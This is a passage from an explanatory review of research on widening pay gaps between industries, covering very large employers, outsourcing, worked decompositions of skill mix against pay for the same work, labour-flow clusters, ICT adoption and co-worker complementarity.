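| Software publishers | 2.7 times | +20% | +0.2 | 6% |
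| Computer systems design | 1.9 times | +1% | +0.9 | 6% |

(Haltiwanger and colleagues report earnings as logarithms, which convert to these figures. The first column of figures averages the two periods.)

Changes in pay account for 84 per cent of the contribution from high-paying industries, while employment growth accounts for 68 per cent of the contribution from low-paying ones. Restaurants, for example, paid only slightly less than before relative to the average, but employed many more people. Typical earnings in the 19 high-paying industries rose from about 2.5 times those in the 11 low-paying ones to about 3.2 times.

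This is industry wage polarisation. However, the records include annual earnings but not hours, so part of the gap may reflect shorter hours in restaurants and shops.

### Very large employers

Firms with more than 10,000 workers expanded sharply in the 30 industries and shrank slightly elsewhere. The 11 low-paying industries increased their share of all jobs by 6.0 percentage points, and these very large firms account for 2.5 points of that. They also account for 1.4 points of the 2.2-point increase in the high-paying industries' share.

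Very large firms in low-paying industries used to pay about 17 per cent more than smaller ones, but by 2012–2018 the difference was about 9 per cent. In high-paying industries, relative earnings rose by 16 per cent at very large firms and 19 per cent at smaller ones.

Many of the low-paying industries are in retail, where national chains have replaced single-shop firms. A cashier who moves from an independent grocer to a chain probably uses similar skills, so a skill map would not show why the chains' pay advantage shrank. The change may have more to do with how large employers set pay or which workers they hire.

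### A similar trend in Germany

*The organizational production of earnings inequalities, Germany 1995–2010* (Tomaskovic-Devey and Melzer, 2020) covers full-time workers' pay at nearly 12,000 workplaces. Industry accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in average pay between workplaces in 1995 and 49 per cent in 2010, and the variation itself grew over that period. If both sets of figures weight workplaces in the same way, industry accounts for roughly three fifths of the growth in variance between workplaces.

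Outsourcing may be one cause. The average German workplace came to employ a slightly narrower range of occupations, and average skill levels came to differ slightly more between workplaces. We would expect both changes if firms outsourced their cleaning and catering, although Tomaskovic-Devey and Melzer could not observe outsourcing directly.

Earlier research found that outsourced jobs in Germany paid 10 to 15 per cent less, even though largely the same people did the work at the same site. In the United States, outsourcing lowered pay by 4 to 7 per cent for cleaners and 8 to 24 per cent for security guards.

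Outsourcing can therefore widen the gap between industries in two ways. It moves low-paid jobs out of high-paying industries, as in the earlier example of the software company's cleaners, and it lowers the pay for those jobs. The skill-barrier argument doesn't explain the fall in pay, because the workers have the same skills before and after outsourcing.

### Skill mix and pay for the same work

An invented example shows how to divide an industry gap into skill mix and pay for the same work.

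| | Cognitive jobs | Hourly pay in cognitive jobs | Physical jobs | Hourly pay in physical jobs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 10% | $40 | 90% | $15 | $17.50 |
| Software | 90% | $60 | 10% | $20 | $56.00 |

The gap in average pay is $38.50. Software has a larger share of cognitive jobs, which pay more than physical jobs in both industries, and it also pays more for each kind of job. To find how much of the gap comes from the mix of jobs, we multiply the difference in the share of cognitive jobs by the difference in pay between cognitive and physical jobs. The result depends on which industry's wages we use.

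| | Due to skill mix | Due to pay for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| At software wages | 0.8 × $40 = $32.00 | $6.50 |
| At restaurant wages | 0.8 × $25 = $20.00 | $18.50 |

Skill mix therefore explains either 83 or 52 per cent of the gap, and both answers are valid. The $12 that moves between columns arises because software has more cognitive jobs and also pays a bigger bonus for them ($20) than for physical ones ($5). If either difference were removed, the $12 would disappear.

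The skill-barrier argument is about the mix and doesn't explain the extra $5 an hour for physical jobs in software.

### How much of the growing gap is skill

Real industries differ in many more ways than this, so Haltiwanger and colleagues used people who change employer to separate workers from firms. They estimated

log(earnings) = worker's part + employer's part + effects of age and year + error

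If cooks who move from restaurants to hospital kitchens usually get a 10 per cent rise, the model attributes the rise to the hospitals. If one cook earns more than others at every employer, it attributes the difference to the cook. An industry's pay premium is the average of the pay differences attributed to its employers.

The variance between industries then has three components: differences in the workers they employ, differences in their premiums, and sorting, which is the extent to which industries with highly paid workers also have high premiums. The table shows how much each component contributed to the growing gap between industries under this method and two others.

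| Share of the growth due to | People who change employer | Workers' age, education and occupation | Average pay by occupation and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between workers | 41% | 22% | 36% |
| Differences in industry premiums | 14% | 33% | 3% |
| Sorting | 45% | 44% | 61% |

Sorting is the largest component by every method, and it is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose there are two industries of equal size. Because of their workers, log pay is 0.3 above average in one and 0.3 below in the other, and premiums add another 0.1 in the same direction. The variance between them is

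0.3² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.16

If the difference due to workers grows from 0.3 to 0.4, the last term rises from 0.06 to 0.08, although neither industry's premium has changed. Sorting can therefore grow because workers became more separated, because premiums diverged, or both. Like the $12 in the restaurant example, it can't be attributed entirely to skill or to pay.

Both the workers' part of log pay and the industry premium seem to have changed. They rose by 0.42 and 0.28 respectively in other information services, and fell by 0.12 and 0.08 in grocery stores. *Rising Top, Falling Bottom* (Haltiwanger, Hyatt and Spletzer, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that premiums rose in the top industries and fell in the bottom ones.

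An earlier paper, *Between Firm Changes in Earnings Inequality* (Haltiwanger and Spletzer, 2020), put much more weight on occupations, concluding that they almost completely account for the growing pay differences between industries. The later work supersedes it, but the two disagree less than they appear to, because changes in premiums alone explain only 3 per cent of the growth in the occupation data. Most of the rest is sorting, which depends on occupations and premiums together.

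There is also a practical limit to how well we can separate the effects of occupation and industry on wages. Half of the most detailed American occupations have essentially all their workers in 20 or fewer industries. If nearly all fast-food cooks work in restaurants, we can't observe what other industries would pay them.

The workers' part of pay also covers much more than the skills on a skill map. It includes anything that raises a person's earnings at every employer, such as working long hours or bargaining well.

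### Industries that exchange workers

If skills keep industries apart, workers should rarely move between those that need different skills. O’Clery and Kinsella (2019), in *Modular structure in labour networks reveals skill basins*, tested this idea with a survey of 1 per cent of British employees from 2009 to 2018. They linked 339 industries according to

link(i, j) = actual moves from i to j / moves expected by chance

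Suppose 1,000 people change industry in a year, of whom 100 leave banks and 50 join insurers. By chance, we would expect 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 people to move from banks to insurers. If 20 do, the link is 20 / 5 = 4.

To find clusters, O'Clery and Kinsella imagined a traveller who wanders along the links and is more likely to take strong ones. A cluster is a group of industries where the traveller tends to get trapped. A short walk produces many small clusters, and a longer one produces fewer, larger ones.

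With a long walk, only two large blocs of industries remained. One contained finance, software, business services and the public sector, and the other retail, farming, manufacturing and construction. O'Clery and Kinsella connect this split to the view that the knowledge economy is leaving many blue-collar workers behind. The split is the closest parallel among industries to the two clusters on the 2018 skill map.

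But a method that gradually merges many clusters into one is likely to pass through a stage with two, whatever the data. The industries in each cluster are therefore more informative than the number of clusters. Retail's position is uncertain because it joined health and education at an intermediate stage but ended up with manufacturing.

O'Clery and Kinsella measured how many people in each city worked in the same cluster as a given industry, and checked whether this predicted the industry's employment growth there from 2010 to 2015. The prediction worked best when industries were divided into 13 clusters rather than two blocs. It also worked better for services than for manufacturing.

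They did not test whether the clusters explain pay. They also treated the clusters as fixed, citing German evidence that such networks change little over short periods, and fixed clusters alone couldn't explain a growing gap.

We also do not know whether skills, rather than location or contacts, produced the clusters. The network combines all occupations, so a receptionist and an engineer who each move from a factory to a bank count towards the same link.

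### Computers and the mix of workers

Automation could widen wage gaps between industries without changing anyone's wage. Suppose a bank employs 50 clerks at $20 an hour and 50 analysts at $50, so average pay is $35. If software replaces half of the clerks, the average rises to $40. Average pay at a restaurant that never had clerks stays the same, so the gap between the industries grows by $5.

Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010), in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, looked for this kind of change in the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. For each education group, they estimated

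change in share of the industry's wage bill = country effect + β₁ × change in ICT use + β₂ × change in other capital + β₃ × growth in output + error

ICT use here means the value of computers and communications equipment relative to the industry's output. In industries where ICT use grew faster, the wage bill share of highly educated workers rose more and that of workers with a middle level of education fell more. The least educated were much less affected, as the routine-biased account predicts. Technology, including research and development, could explain up to a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates.

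Michaels and colleagues describe their results mainly as correlations. As a check, they used American industries' initial reliance on computers to predict later computer use in the same industries abroad, and got similar results. The same industries tended to raise their workers' education levels in every country, even though labour market institutions differed greatly.

The study measures the mix of workers in each industry rather than the pay gap between industries. Its method assumes that each education group has a single national wage, which the country effects absorb. It therefore does little to explain why a software company might pay more than a restaurant for the same work.

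American occupational data fit the bank example. In the 19 high-paying industries that Haltiwanger and colleagues identified, office and administrative jobs declined considerably as a share of employment between 2002 and 2016, while computing, business and finance jobs grew.

The routine-biased account does worse at explaining which industries changed most. It predicts the largest changes in manufacturing, but only 2 of the 86 manufacturing industries, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors, are among the 30 industries that drove the American trend. Automation may have had its main effect on factories before 1996, but that would not explain why restaurants and shops contributed so much to the trend afterwards.

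Haltiwanger and colleagues also question the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo use to explain why automation widened pay gaps. In that model, a worker can earn the same at any employer, so industry premiums and sorting can't exist. Automation might still have started the change, but a full explanation would need to include employers with some power over pay.

### The move from factories to services

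Bárány and Siegel (2017), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, argue that polarisation began long before computers became cheap. They divided the American economy into manufacturing (including mining and construction), low-skilled services such as shops and entertainment, and high-skilled services such as finance and healthcare. Manufacturing was in the middle of the pay scale. From 1960 to 2007, pay in both kinds of services rose relative to manufacturing, and both employed a growing share of workers.

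Bárány and Siegel found wage polarisation in the strict sense across sectors. Their main comparison adjusted for sex, race and experience but not for education, so wages in high-skilled services may have risen partly because the sector employed more graduates.

Their explanation is that productivity grew faster in manufacturing than in services. Factories needed fewer workers because people did not buy enough extra goods to keep them all employed. Services needed more workers and had to raise pay to attract them.

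The rise in pay depends on how well workers' skills transfer between industries. Suppose a machinist earns $20 an hour in a factory but could earn only $16 in a restaurant because she is less skilled at that work. Restaurants must raise their pay by a quarter before she will move. If people were equally good at all kinds of work, a tiny rise would be enough. The model therefore includes a kind of skill barrier, but the barrier is constant, and pay changes because productivity grows faster in manufacturing.

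Bárány and Siegel estimate that this process explains 33 to 59 per cent of the rise in service pay relative to manufacturing, and 62 to 99 per cent of the shift in employment. Their explanation overlaps with the routine-biased account, since about half of routine workers were in manufacturing. In a later review, *Job Polarization, Structural Transformation and Biased Technological Change*, they propose a model in which technology can change differently for each combination of sector and occupation.

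They also attribute much of the change in occupational pay to industries. Industry effects account for about half to three quarters of manual workers' gain relative to routine workers, and for all or nearly all of the gain in professional and managerial pay. However, an industry's average wage depends on whom it employs. When a software company outsources its cleaners, this method records an industry gain and an equal occupational loss for the engineers, even though their pay hasn't changed. The industry effects may therefore partly reflect skill mix.

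The low-paying industries that grew after 1996 don't fit the explanation well. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that the 11 low-paying industries grew while their relative earnings fell by about 7 per cent. If restaurants and shops had to attract reluctant workers from factories, their relative pay should have risen. Crowding would fit the fall in relative earnings better, since displaced workers with few alternatives could fill the new jobs without a rise in pay. Shorter hours or less competition between employers would fit too.

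### Colleagues and employers

A worker's skills can also be worth more in one firm than another. Neffke (2019), in *The value of complementary co-workers*, studied this with records on the whole Swedish population from 2001 to 2010. He sorted people into 491 types of education. For each pair of types, he measured how often workplaces employ both (synergy) and the similarity of the occupations they lead to (substitutability). Doctors and medical secretaries, for example, often work together but can't do each other's jobs.

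For each worker, Neffke averaged these measures across colleagues and estimated

synergy = α + β × substitutability + complementarity

Complementarity is the part of a worker's synergy with colleagues that substitutability doesn't explain. Neffke used three quarters of the population to measure the links between types of education, and the remaining quarter to test how those links relate to pay. Workers with many complementary colleagues and few substitutes earned more, and people tended to move towards such workplaces during their careers. Neffke suggests that this helps explain why large workplaces and big cities pay more.

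Working alongside people with different skills might also help explain industry wage premiums. An accountant may be more productive at a software company full of engineers than at a firm full of other accountants. Any resulting premium would be a return to a combination of skills, but a map of each worker's own skills would not show it.

Neffke's pay results cover only men in the private sector with more than a secondary education, so we can learn little from them about cleaners or cooks. Cleaners' pay falls when they are outsourced, even if they stay in the same building. Employers' pay policies or bargaining power are a more likely cause of this drop than complementarity.

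### The missing comparison with skill clusters

None of these researchers compared industry pay with the socio-cognitive and sensory-physical clusters, and no other study seems to have done so. The case for skill polarisation is therefore much weaker for industries than for occupations, where Frank at least found a correlation between cognitive share and pay. The nearest equivalent for industries is the finding that differences between workers account for 22 to 41 per cent of the growth in the gap, plus an unknown part of the contribution from sorting. Many of those differences have nothing to do with the two clusters.

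A direct comparison would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could calculate the cognitive share of industry i as

K(i) = Σ_j share(i, j) × cognitive(j)

where share(i, j) is the fraction of the industry's workers in occupation j. They could then check whether these shares moved further apart, or whether the extra pay that goes with a high share grew.

Researchers would also need to compare the same occupation in different industries. The cause would more likely be the market for cleaners' skills if cleaners' pay fell behind equally in restaurants, hospitals and software companies, and something about the employers if it fell behind only in some industries.
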